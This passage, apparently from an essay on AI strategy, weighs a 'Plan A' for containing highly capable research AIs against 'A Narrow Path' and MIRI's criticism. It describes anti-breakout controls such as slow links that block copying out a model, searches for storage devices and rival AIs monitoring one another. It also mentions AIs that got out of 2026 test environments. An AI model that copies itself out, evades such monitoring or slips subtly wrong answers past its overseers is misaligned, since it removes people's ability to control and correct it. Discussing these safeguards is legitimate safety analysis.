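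Plan A would deliberately break two of A Narrow Path's conditions. Its AIs would do AI research, and they could take over most white-collar jobs. Plan A relies mainly on the condition against breakout for safety. Data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search people for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies and countries would watch one another. These controls are far stricter than those in the test environments of 2026, but the AIs inside would also be far more capable than the ones that got out of those environments.

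MIRI's team calls relying on AI for alignment research an irresponsible gamble. Plan A would contain and monitor the AIs, and use their early work to make them more trustworthy. This is a more careful gamble than a race between companies would allow, but it still requires people to recognise subtly wrong answers from AIs cleverer than most of them.
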